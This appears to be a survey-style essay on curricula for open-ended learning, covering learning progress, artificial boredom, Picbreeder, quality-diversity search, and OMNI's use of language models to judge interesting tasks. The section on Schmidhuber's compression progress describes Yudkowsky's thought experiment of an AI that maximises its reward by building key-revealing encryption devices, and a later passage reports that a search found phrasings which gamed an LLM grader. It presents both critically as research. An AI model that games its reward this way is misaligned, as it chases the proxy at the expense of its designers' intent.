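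Many curricula choose tasks that the agent completes sometimes but not always, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor too hard. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain that this rule can fail when success depends partly on chance. For example, an agent can only collect jungle planks if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, its success rate can't exceed 20%, however well it plays. The curriculum would keep assigning the task because it looks moderately difficult, long after the agent had nothing left to learn about it.

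Their curriculum instead keeps two running averages of the success rate for each task. The fast average, p_fast, follows recent attempts closely. The slow average, p_slow, is a further smoothing of the fast one, so it lags behind. Learning progress is the distance between them:

LP = |p_fast − p_slow|

When success stays level for long enough, whether at 0%, 20% or 100%, the slow average catches up and the distance shrinks to zero.

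A measured success rate fluctuates even if the agent is not learning, so the curriculum can mistake luck for progress. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out the size of this problem for a simple estimate that compares success at two moments, Δt apart, with n attempts at each. The expected squared error in the estimated rate of learning is approximately

2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

Here σ² is the variance of a single attempt's outcome, and μ″ measures how sharply the true learning curve bends. The first term comes from luck and is larger when the two moments are close together, while the second is larger when they are far apart, because the estimate then misses recent changes in the pace of learning.

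Averaging reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task by chance half the time, and the program measures its success rate over two separate sets of 200 attempts. The two rates will differ by about 0.04 on average. Because the program takes the absolute value of the difference, both a rise and a fall count as progress, so a random task can still get a little practice.

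The measure uses an absolute value because agents forget. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried a version that counted only improvements, and its agent repeatedly lost and relearned large groups of skills. In their example, the agent happens to get better at collecting saplings, so the curriculum assigns saplings more often. The agent then spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface tasks, which the curriculum also assigns more often. Meanwhile, it forgets how to mine. This version gives no score for falling success, so the curriculum doesn't respond until the agent has almost completely lost its underground skills. With the absolute difference, a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.60, so the agent gets more mining practice as soon as its success at mining starts to fall.

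Before taking the difference, the program passes both averages through a function that stretches out low success rates:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

A rise from 1% to 5% then scores about 0.24, and a rise from 95% to 99% about 0.005. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many things at least occasionally, and they count an item as learned at a success rate of 5%. The curriculum gives about 90% of the practice to roughly the top fifth of tasks. The other tasks still get some practice so that the program can detect if progress starts there.

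When the program picked target items at random and rewarded the agent only for obtaining the target, the agent learned 17 of the 107 items. Adding a small bonus for obtaining any item on the list raised this to 43. Withdrawing the bonus for items the agent already obtained more than 10% of the time raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82, or 79 in the version that ignored forgetting.

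Most of the increase therefore came from the bonuses, and Kanitscheider and colleagues did not test the curriculum without them. They describe the study as "partial work". They show only one run of each method because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they say results varied little between runs.

### Two tasks with the same score

The measure's main weakness shows up with just four tasks and some made-up success rates:

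| Task | Slow average | Fast average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect dirt (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Obtain an item that does not exist (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make an iron tool (a new skill) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Collect seven pieces of wood | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The curriculum rightly drops the first two tasks. It also gives the iron tool and the seven pieces of wood equal practice, although the tool lets the agent do new things and the seventh piece of wood hardly matters. Stretching out the low success rates does not help, because both scores change from 0.15 to about 0.14. Any rule that uses only the two averages must rate these tasks the same.

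This takes up little practice time when the list is short, because the agent soon masters the wood and gets bored. An endless list can keep supplying variations, like the silverware arrangements. If the agent is improving at the same rate on ten new skills and 990 such variations, the new skills get 1% of the practice.

A learner that generalises well has some protection against trivial variations. If an agent that can collect six pieces of wood succeeds at seven on its first attempt, there is no progress to measure, and boredom removes the variation at once. But Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent received its goals as arbitrary codes, so it could not tell from them that one task resembled another. Generalising would also not help with variations that need separate practice, such as balancing ever stranger objects on a spoon. Their experiment could not show how serious this weakness is,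 because all 107 items came from *Minecraft*, whose designers had already decided what was worth making.

Another problem is that a difficult but valuable skill scores zero, like the impossible task, until the agent first succeeds at it. Learning progress can therefore reward an agent for continuing with something, but not for starting it. In the *Minecraft* experiment, the bonus for obtaining any item helped by giving the agent a reason to try things before it had made measurable progress.

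### A device that reveals keys

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, suggested that the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data with a random key and later reveals the key.

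Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like noise, and the AI needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace those bits with the key, a short decryption program and the instruction "a million 1s". This saves more than 990,000 bits in one step. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

Artificial boredom does not stop this, because it responds to a lack of progress and every new key brings as much progress as the last. Even if the AI learned that every stream decrypts to nothing but 1s, it could not compress the next one before it had the key, because with good encryption, correctly guessing the message does not help predict the encrypted stream.

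*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a nearly identical objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which a random-number generator produces a long sequence from a hidden starting value, or seed. Looks finds that the objection fails against an agent with unlimited computing power, because the agent can store a short piece of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until one fits. This description is already short, so learning the seed saves nothing.

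If the agent also counts running time, by adding the logarithm of the time to the program's length, the saving is still only about log n bits for a seed of n bits, or 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. But no real machine can try 2²⁵⁶ seeds. Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, and Looks concludes that the objection holds for such agents.

An ideal reward for information gain would work better. A perfect Bayesian agent could infer the key from the encrypted stream and would then have nothing left to learn from the device. However long the stream, the agent could never learn more than the 256 bits of the key from one device. It could still keep building devices, just as it could keep opening drawers of assorted screws, but the reward from each device would no longer grow with the length of the stream.

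Looks's remedy is to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. The agent would be rewarded for compressing the knowledge in books or images of human faces, but not for compressing the output of a random-number generator. He admits that this is less elegant. Someone must also decide beforehand which data matter, which the compression principle was supposed to make unnecessary. According to Arbital, forbidding one bad solution is unlikely to help much, because the AI's next-best option is often something similar that nobody has forbidden.

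A better reply for existing systems is that the objection depends on how they use the measure. Yudkowsky's AI is rewarded for compression progress and can build whatever maximises it. Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent is rewarded for obtaining items, while a separate program uses learning progress to choose the next item from a fixed list. The agent gains nothing by manufacturing progress, and none of its tasks would let it build a device to do so. An open-ended system that invents its own tasks has less protection, since it could keep adding puzzles that are easy to make and yield learning progress when solved.

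### Boredom as a human value

Yudkowsky (2009) also objects to assuming that every intelligent agent will feel boredom just because every agent has to divide its time between exploring and using what it already knows. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities whose loss would take away most of the future's value.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would spend much of its effort on finding better methods. As improvements became rarer, it would search less and manufacture more, until it was repeating the best known method indefinitely. This is efficient for making paperclips, and nothing in the AI's goal would make the repetition unpleasant. According to Yudkowsky, people may have acquired boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but they now value new experience for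 its own sake.

One could reply that the paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has run out of useful things to discover. In a large, unfamiliar world, an efficient agent would also avoid repeating itself, because revisiting the same place would teach it little. Boredom is therefore useful to many kinds of agent, at least for a while. But the paperclip maker would explore only as long as that helps it make more paperclips, so this reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point.

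Schmidhuber's reply is stronger because he doesn't expect a machine to become curious by itself. He argues that engineers should build curiosity in from the start, because an agent with limited computing power and rare rewards might take far too long to learn that curiosity is useful. An agent rewarded for learning progress will leave an activity it has mastered, even if the agent has no other goal. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which shows that a designer has to choose to build such an agent and that the result need not match human boredom.

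Human boredom has features that a progress formula lacks. Yudkowsky points out that nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with the habit of learning from evidence, although both repeat the same process. He thinks people should look for novelty somewhere between these extremes. One commenter on his essay doubted that this describes people in general, since many are content to keep winning the same way for years. Another noticed that interest in strawberries recovers after a few months, even though the eater presumably has nothing left to learn about them.

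Looks adds that people often spoil their own enjoyment by taking the quickest reward first. He attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward r after a delay t is worth roughly r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts this way would take 6 units of pleasure now over 10 tomorrow, because 10/(1 + 1) is 5. The same person would choose 10 units in eleven days over 6 in ten, because 10/12 is more than 6/11. Looks suggests that people therefore favour works of art that release their surprises slowly. An agent with the usual discount factor γ never reverses its preference like this, so it would not need art to release surprises slowly.

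Yudkowsky's idea of worthwhile novelty is otherwise close to Schmidhuber's. He describes it, to a first approximation, as something with a learnable element that earlier insights do not cover. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same activity. A person who has finished a level of *Super Mario Bros.* will not find it new if every pixel changes colour slightly, but Yudkowsky imagines aliens who would. A curriculum that lists each colour scheme as a separate task will also treat each one as new if its agent has to practise them separately. For its artificial boredom to match a person's, the curriculum needs information about which differences matter to people.

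## How can human culture be turned into a measure of interest?

People show which differences matter to them whenever they pick one picture over another, label a photograph or write a review. Researchers have turned each of these activities into a score that a search program can maximise. Methods that need a person at every step are slow. Replacing the person with a model speeds up the search, but the search can then drift towards things that only the model rates highly.

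### Breeding pictures by hand

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each point's colour and brightness from its position. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and visitors selected the ones they found most appealing. The program then copied the networks behind the selected pictures, with random changes, to make the next 15. Visitors could publish their pictures, and anyone could continue breeding from them.

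Most pictures that such networks can draw are uninterpretable blobs, according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), yet visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull and a butterfly. The site had no overall goal. When researchers later rewarded the same evolutionary algorithm for getting closer to the skull or the butterfly, it could not find either picture again, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012).

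*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traced a Picbreeder picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. A program that rewarded likeness to a car would probably have discarded the face. Other automatic methods have since come closer to reproducing Picbreeder images, but they were given the finished picture as a target, and Picbreeder's visitors had no target.

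The human signal here is the visitor's selection. It needs no formula, because a picture has offspring only if somebody picks it, but researchers can also turn the selections into a number afterwards. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) uses a fitness measure that depends on the descendants users went on to publish, so a picture scores higher both for attracting people and for leading to further pictures worth publishing.

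The drawback is that this takes a lot of human attention. Visitors typically went through a little over 20 generations before publishing, so they looked at about 300 pictures for each one they published. At that rate, people looked at roughly three million pictures to produce the 9,758 published ones in Earle and colleagues' data. The published pictures also reflect the visitors' tastes. One prolific user kept to clean basic shapes and straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces.

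### Distance from existing work

Museums and libraries already hold works that people chose to make and keep. A program can use these choices as a human signal by scoring a new work on its distance from the nearest work in such a collection.

As an invented example, suppose a library holds three research papers, each described by four keywords:

- malaria, children, bed nets, Kenya
- malaria, adults, drugs, India
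- measles, children, vaccine, Peru

The similarity of two papers is the number of keywords they share, divided by four. The novelty of a new paper x is one minus its similarity to the most similar paper y in the library:

novelty(x) = 1 − max sim(x, y)

Four new papers arrive:

| Keywords of the new paper | Most keywords shared with one old paper | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| malaria, children, vaccine, Kenya | 3 | 0.25 |
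| malaria, star signs, shoe size, Tuesdays | 1 | 0.75 |
| penicillin, mould, bacteria, infection | 0 | 1 |
| doorknob, tariff, otter, violet | 0 | 1 |

The vaccine trial could save many lives, but it gets the lowest score. The discovery of penicillin ties with four words picked at random from a dictionary. The formula measures only how rare a combination is, so a paper's truth or usefulness can't affect its score.

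A finer comparison would make this worse. It might treat penicillin, malaria and measles as related because they all belong to medicine. The penicillin paper would then score lower, and the random words would remain at the top. Adding each new paper to the library doesn't help, because the next four random words will almost certainly score 1 again. Citations would eventually show which paper mattered, but they come too late to guide a program that has to choose what to pursue now.

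Some systems for making art therefore combine distance from existing art with resemblance to it. Creative Adversarial Networks, which Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced in 2017, train one network to generate images and another to classify them by comparison with historical paintings. The generator does well if the second network classifies its image as art but cannot match it to a style. With ten styles, the ideal image would have a 10% probability of belonging to each. These criteria exclude random static, but an image that falls between ten styles isn't necessarily worth looking at. Work that broke with all earlier art might also fail to be classified as art.

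The system in *Breaking the Mould* (2020) also compares its new pictures with its earlier ones. Neural networks learn to tell the system's pictures from those of famous artists, and the system uses these networks to steer its search away from its established style. Somebody has to choose the artists before the search begins, which is again a human judgement about value.

### Recognisable variety

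In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed the Innovation Engine, which uses labels as its source of human judgement. They wanted a search for novelty to produce new kinds of picture, such as churches and obelisks, instead of endless static. To do this, they used an image classifier, a network trained on labelled photographs to assign pictures to categories.

The search uses MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that divides an archive into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. In the early versions, according to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), the classifier's categories defined the cells and its confidence measured quality. If the picture in the "church" cell has a confidence of 0.5 and a new picture scores 0.6 for "church", the new one replaces it. The program then makes random changes to pictures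 from the archive and repeats the process. A slight variation on a church can't take up a new cell, so the archive doesn't fill up with the trivial variations that novelty search can produce.

But a classifier can be confident and wrong. The same three researchers had already shown this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), where they used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of the pictures received high confidence although people could not recognise anything in them. The classifier had learned to sort photographs, and these pictures scored highly despite being unlike any photograph.

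Even a perfect classifier would measure only whether a picture is recognisable. A passport photograph, for example, is easy to recognise but rarely interesting. The list of categories also limits the search, since a picture of something not on the list has no cell of its own. According to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, which studies quality-diversity search for sounds, the long-term aim is an Innovation Engine that needs no labelled data.

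### Asking people what looks similar

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, replaced the list of categories with differences learned from people. They showed people three items and asked which of two was more like the third, which is easier than naming every way pictures can differ.

A model turns each item into a short list of numbers, z, and training adjusts the model until distances between these lists agree with the answers. If the person judged item 2 to be more like item 1 than item 3 is, the model's error is

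max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1, item 2 lies 0.8 from item 1, and item 3 lies only 0.5 from it. The error is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.4. Training then moves items 1 and 2 closer together and items 1 and 3 further apart, until the error reaches zero.

Each number in the list becomes one dimension of a MAP-Elites archive. As the search finds new kinds of item, the program collects more comparisons and retrains the model, because answers about early, mostly poor items may be of little use for later ones.

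Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible, using the arm's true position to simulate the human answers. When everything found during the search was counted, the method scored 72.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for a search that used the true positions directly and 53.0 for the best method without feedback. Its score fell to 56.4 when only the solutions in its final archive were counted, so the learned dimensions led it to discard many useful solutions. Real people would also make mistakes and disagree, which the simulation did not include.

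In a test with generated images, a model trained on real human comparisons supplied the answers. The test measured quality with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the internet to turn images and text into lists of numbers that are close together when a caption fits a picture. In a study with 50 participants, people preferred the resulting set of images in 58.4% of judgements, and preferred a set chosen from random samples only for matching the prompt in 31.9%. They also found the first set more varied, by 66.7% to 24.8%.

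*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method, in which people judge which two of three items are most alike and which two differ most. It leaves differences between people's preferences to future work. One person may group pictures by colour and another by subject, and a single set of dimensions has to compromise between them. Both methods also collect only judgements of similarity. People can agree that two teaspoons look different without wanting to see either, so an item's value has to come from a separate score.

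### A language model as critic

A program can use a language model to judge quality directly. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used one language model to write short texts and another to grade them. For a story about a spy and a politician, they gave the grading model a yes-or-no question about whether the text was a good story on that topic. The quality score depended on how much more probable the model made "yes" than "no". They used similar questions to place the story between romance and horror, and between a happy and a tragic ending.

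These answers fill a MAP-Elites archive. At each step, the program puts an archived story into a prompt and the writing model produces a similar one. The new story enters the archive if it fills an empty cell or scores higher than the cell's current story. No human has to rate the stories during the search. The human signal comes from the models' training text and the researchers' choice of questions.

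Bradley and colleagues found that this search clearly beat four alternatives on the language model's own grades, but had a smaller advantage in people's ratings. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the search scored 0.772, while repeatedly prompting a model with the same three examples scored 0.767. People rated individual texts from the simpler method slightly higher, averaging 4.1 against 3.9.

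The language model and the human raters assigned a text to the same category, such as romance or horror, in 83% of cases, while two human raters agreed in 80%. The raters were a small and fairly uniform group of co-authors and colleagues, who did not know which method had produced each text. People also agree more easily on whether a story is a romance than on whether it is interesting.

The model's quality grades matched human ratings less well for the highest-graded texts, those from 0.995 to 1, than for lower-graded texts. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that produced high grades without being good writing. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, which affects the texts that a search is most likely to keep.

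The archive also varies only along the dimensions that someone chooses. When Bradley and colleagues asked whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A human writer would care about that interaction, but it affected neither of the archive's dimensions. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking the language model to propose the dimensions as well.

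These results date from 2023, and the grader in the story experiments was far weaker than current models. A better grader might close some of the gap at the top, but a person or another model would still have to decide what to grade.

### Scoring simulated life

Artificial-life researchers study simulations in which simple rules can produce lifelike patterns, and they have mostly had to find good rules by trial and error. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to search for these rules. Their program runs a simulation, uses CLIP to turn its images into lists of numbers, and compares the lists.

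The program can search for a simulation that matches a description, such as "a caterpillar". It can also search for a set of simulations that all look different, or for one that keeps changing. For the last of these, it compares the image at each time T with every earlier image:

score = average over T of the highest similarity between image T and any earlier image

A low score means that the simulation rarely returns to anything like its past. The calculation is the same as for the research papers, except that CLIP's numbers replace the keywords and the simulation's own history replaces the library.

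Kumar and colleagues tested it on relatives of Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid lives or dies depending on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive. There are 262,144 possible rules of this kind, few enough to score them all. The Game of Life, which has fascinated people for decades, came in the top 5%. That is encouraging, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, and they did not ask people whether the others near the top were as interesting.

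The researchers searched for sets of varied simulations and judged the results by eye. The variety seemed more meaningful to them when the search used CLIP than when it compared pixels. In Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, the search with CLIP found many unfamiliar forms that resemble cells and bacteria under a microscope.

CLIP learns from the captions people write for pictures. Captions describe what a picture shows, so the numbers CLIP gives a picture are likely to change little when a few pixels change, and more when a blob starts to look like a cell. The distance between two pictures' numbers is therefore a better measure of which differences people would notice. But captions don't usually record whether a picture was worth taking, so this distance leaves out value for the same reason the distance between keywords does.

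It also doesn't account for what a discovery might lead to. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a later paper in this line, stresses the importance of stepping stones, which are discoveries that precede more valuable ones although nobody could foresee their use. The face that led to the car was a stepping stone, and Picbreeder's visitors kept it because they liked it as a face.

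### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues' 2026 study is the most direct attempt so far to replace human choosers. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, which accept both images and text, make the selections. The model could start afresh or from an earlier picture. In each generation it saw 15 pictures and picked parents for the next, and after 20 generations it published one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rated the pictures in the archive. The instructions described the system but set no goal.

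Each run produced 2,000 pictures, and Earle and colleagues repeated each set-up six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured how closely the archive matched the names of 1,824 everyday objects, how varied its pictures looked, and how varied their meanings were, judging by captions that Gemini wrote. Higher is better in every column:

| Who made the choices | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
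|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

In the standard set-up, the model found recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choices. It kept returning to the same few pictures and published dozens of near-copies of them. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random ones increased the variety, though the pictures were often less refined.

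Variety also increased when Earle and colleagues gave the model a different personality for each session, drawn from a list of 1,000. This version scored slightly higher than people on variety of meaning. But 10–20% of its archive consisted of uninterpretable, mostly grey patterns, which Earle and colleagues compare to the images that fool classifiers. Gemini also wrote the captions used to measure variety of meaning, so patterns it misread could raise the score by receiving unusual captions. The researchers still found the human archive more varied and evocative.

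The newer Gemini 3 Pro performed worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was even more prone to refining the same picture repeatedly.

### Does text carry human interest?

Using a language model to judge interest depends on the argument by Zhang and colleagues that such a model has already learned people's sense of it. The argument has three premises:

1. People write about what they find interesting and what they find boring.
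2. A model that learns to predict their writing also learns what people find interesting.
3. With a suitable prompt, the model will apply this knowledge to a new case.

If these claims are true, a program can use human interest as a measure without anyone defining it. Zhang and colleagues see this as the main advantage, because people can usually recognise something interesting even if they cannot say why it is.

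What people write is a biased sample of their interests. Someone may enjoy the same walk every day and never mention it, while a company pays for thousands of words about a dull product. People who write a lot also influence the model more than people who write little. The interests expressed in the text therefore only partly overlap with what people would choose to do.

We can be fairly confident that a model trained on human writing learns what people describe as interesting. The phrase "I couldn't put it down" appears more often in reviews of thrillers than in discussions of tax forms, and a model that missed this would make worse predictions. But the model learns what people say, so if reviewers flatter bad books, it learns to predict praise for them.

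The weakest premise is that a prompt recovers the model's knowledge of human taste. A model may have this knowledge and still base its answer on something else, such as the wording of the question. The prompt can also supply some of the taste. Zhang and colleagues' prompt included examples of interesting choices, so part of the judgement came from the researchers who selected the examples.

Bradley and colleagues' results support this premise for simple labels, since the model agreed with people about which stories were romances. They count against it for the highest-scoring texts, which a search had in effect selected for scoring well with the model. The Picbreeder experiment is less direct evidence, because Earle and colleagues had the models make their own selections rather than predict what a person would choose.

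Other researchers often take the conclusion for granted. Hughes and colleagues, for example, state that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness, but they cite Zhang and colleagues for this and add no independent evidence. The conclusion is also hardest to rely on where an open-ended system most needs it, because a successful system will reach things that nobody has written about. The model then has to extend human taste to cases that its training text does not cover.

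## What happens when a language model chooses which tasks to learn?

Zhang and colleagues apply their argument about human writing in a curriculum called OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness). It combines learning progress with a foundation model prompted to predict which tasks people would find interesting. The foundation model is meant to filter out the silverware arrangements that learning progress alone would let through.

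### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI starts with a fixed list of tasks and repeats these steps during training:

1. The program tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate t and random actions succeed at a rate t₀, the corrected rate is (t − t₀)/(1 − t₀). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time where random actions succeed 20% of the time gets 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.
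2. From these rates, the program computes each task's learning progress in much the same way as Kanitscheider and colleagues did, and gives tasks with more progress a larger weight.
3. Among the tasks it has not yet classified, it takes the one with the highest success rate and puts it on a list of interesting tasks.
4. It sends the language model a prompt that presents the tasks on this list as things the agent already does well, and asks whether each remaining task is interesting. Tasks that the model calls boring go on a second list. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until every task is on one of the two lists.
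5. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. The chance of practising a task is then its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same progress, so each has a weight of 1. With learning progress alone, the interesting tasks get 15/105, or about 14%, of the training. After step 5, the boring tasks have a combined weight of 0.09, and the interesting tasks' share rises to 15/15.09, or about 99%. Each boring task is then chosen about once in 15,000 choices. A valuable task that the model misjudged as boring would be chosen just as rarely.

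In the first experiment, the prompt for GPT-3 included the player's goal, which was to learn as many different skills as possible, and three worked examples. In one example, the player can already collect wood. The sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as not interesting, and making one, two or three stone swords as interesting. In these answers, a repetitive task is boring only if the player can already do something very similar.

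### Three experiments

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks unrelated to survival, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe, and called these interesting. They added 90 boring tasks by changing the quantity, as in "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks so hard that the program always recorded a failure. A uniformly random curriculum would select an impossible task about 91% of the time.

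BabyAI is a grid world of small rooms in which the agent follows written instructions. The instructions are to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. Each task is a sequence of one to five instructions, which makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks. In this experiment, GPT-4 judged which tasks were interesting.

The third experiment took place in a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulator, and had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 received the tasks the agent could and could not do, and proposed three new ones meant to be both learnable and interesting. It also specified the conditions the program checks to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Practice was then divided among the growing set of tasks according to learning progress, without the 0.001 multiplier. Both alternatives drew their tasks at random.

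Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times. These are the median numbers of tasks learned:

| Experiment | Success rate needed | Uniform choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress and 3 for uniform choice. It also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. This is probably because the boring tasks repeat basic skills, so an agent that can find iron has already learned most of what it needs to collect two pieces. The agent also received each task as a set of words, so "collect 2 iron" looked similar to "collect iron".

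The gain in BabyAI was much smaller in absolute terms. Eight tasks are well under 1% of the list, and the average success rate over all tasks was 0.75%, compared with 0.59% for learning progress. Most of the tasks were far too hard for the agent, whichever curriculum it used.

### Agreement with a hand-written judge

To test the language model's verdicts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with an oracle, a rule they wrote themselves. In Crafter, the oracle gives full weight to the 15 chosen tasks and multiplies the weights of the rest by 0.001. In BabyAI, it gives full weight only to the four tasks with a single instruction, because the agent should learn those first. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both games, and only one of the differences they tested was statistically significant.

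This is good evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could reproduce the researchers' classification. It is weaker evidence that the models can identify what people find interesting, because Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks were boring and put examples of the distinction in the prompt. In Crafter, GPT-3 only had to continue a pattern in which repeats of a known task are boring. The BabyAI examples even explain that recombining familiar instructions is not interesting. The oracle shows that a few lines of code could apply these rules, so the language model is only really useful where nobody can write such a rule.

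Two more versions of the Crafter experiment, with shorter training, used different kinds of boring task. In one, Zhang and colleagues made the boring tasks by joining pairs of interesting ones, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress and 101 for the oracle.

The other version added synonyms, so that "gather wood" appeared alongside "collect wood". OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress and well below the oracle's 389. It learned more of the interesting tasks than learning progress did, 66 against 53. The oracle treated synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting too. OMNI may have fallen behind because "gather wood" seems redundant after "collect wood" to an English speaker, while an agent that has never seen the word "gather" still has to learn what it means. A modified version of OMNI that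 gave the language model more information about the agent did about as well as the oracle.

The kitchen experiment doesn't use a prepared list of boring tasks, but its baselines are weak. A random task could require up to ten conditions in sequence, such as breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up some bread. GPT-4 could suggest something as easy as finding the coffee machine. Much of the gap between 13 tasks and 2 may therefore come from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting. A fairer comparison would ask GPT-4 for learnable tasks without mentioning interest.

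GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Newer models may make better judgements, but random kitchen tasks would be no better as a baseline.

### Rewarding sensible goals

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with other curricula, but not with curiosity rewards such as random network distillation. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had already compared an earlier method with such rewards. At each step, their program describes the agent's surroundings in words and asks a language model for suitable goals. The agent earns a reward if it then does something close enough to a suggestion.

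To measure closeness, a second language model turns each suggested goal g, and a description c of what the agent just did, into lists of numbers. The program then computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction:

r = the highest sim(c, g) over all suggestions, if it exceeds a threshold T; otherwise 0

Suppose T is 0.9 and the suggestions are "chop tree" and "drink water". If the agent chops a tree, the similarities might be 0.98 and 0.3, so the reward is 0.98. The program removes goals the agent has already achieved in the same episode, so the agent can't collect the reward again by chopping more trees. OMNI, by contrast, takes into account what the agent has learned over all of training.

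Du and colleagues also used Crafter, but kept its survival tasks and added many actions that might be pointless, such as eating a zombie. With no outside reward, their agent achieved about 6 of the game's milestones per episode. An agent given only sensible goals by an oracle achieved about 9, and one using random network distillation achieved fewer than 3.

The most informative comparison was with an agent rewarded for each goal the game could express, sensible or not, the first time it achieved that goal in an episode. Both agents had an incentive to try new things, and the main difference was that the language model steered one of them away from nonsensical goals. The agent without the language model also stayed below 3 milestones.

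Only about 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible and achievable in the situation, and nearly a third of the goals that earned a reward went against common sense. The model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. Du and colleagues give this as an example of how a missing suggestion can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill, and they suggest adding a curiosity reward to cover such gaps. An agent rewarded for novelty would have at least some chance of discovering the skill.

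A second experiment compared the language model's judgements with people's. In Housekeep, a simulated robot tidies a room, and a survey of where people think objects belong determines the correct places. Across four rooms, the model correctly identified 88–94% of wrong places but only 50–88% of right ones. Some of its errors were debatable, such as labelling the living-room table a correct place for a vase. Before any training on the correct answers, the robot did better than the alternatives in three of the four rooms, and it was much more successful in the two rooms where the model had best identified the right places.

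These judgements are closer to common sense than to interest. Most people agree that a vase doesn't belong in the sink, but that doesn't make moving it an interesting skill to learn. The method also needs a program that can describe the agent's surroundings and actions in words. When Du and colleagues replaced the perfect descriptions in Crafter with those of a trained captioning model, performance fell but remained fairly good.

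### Inventing the world as well as the task

OMNI can only choose tasks its simulator allows. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended it by having a language model write each environment as a computer program. In principle, this could produce any task a computer can simulate, but so far OMNI-EPIC has used only one physics simulator.

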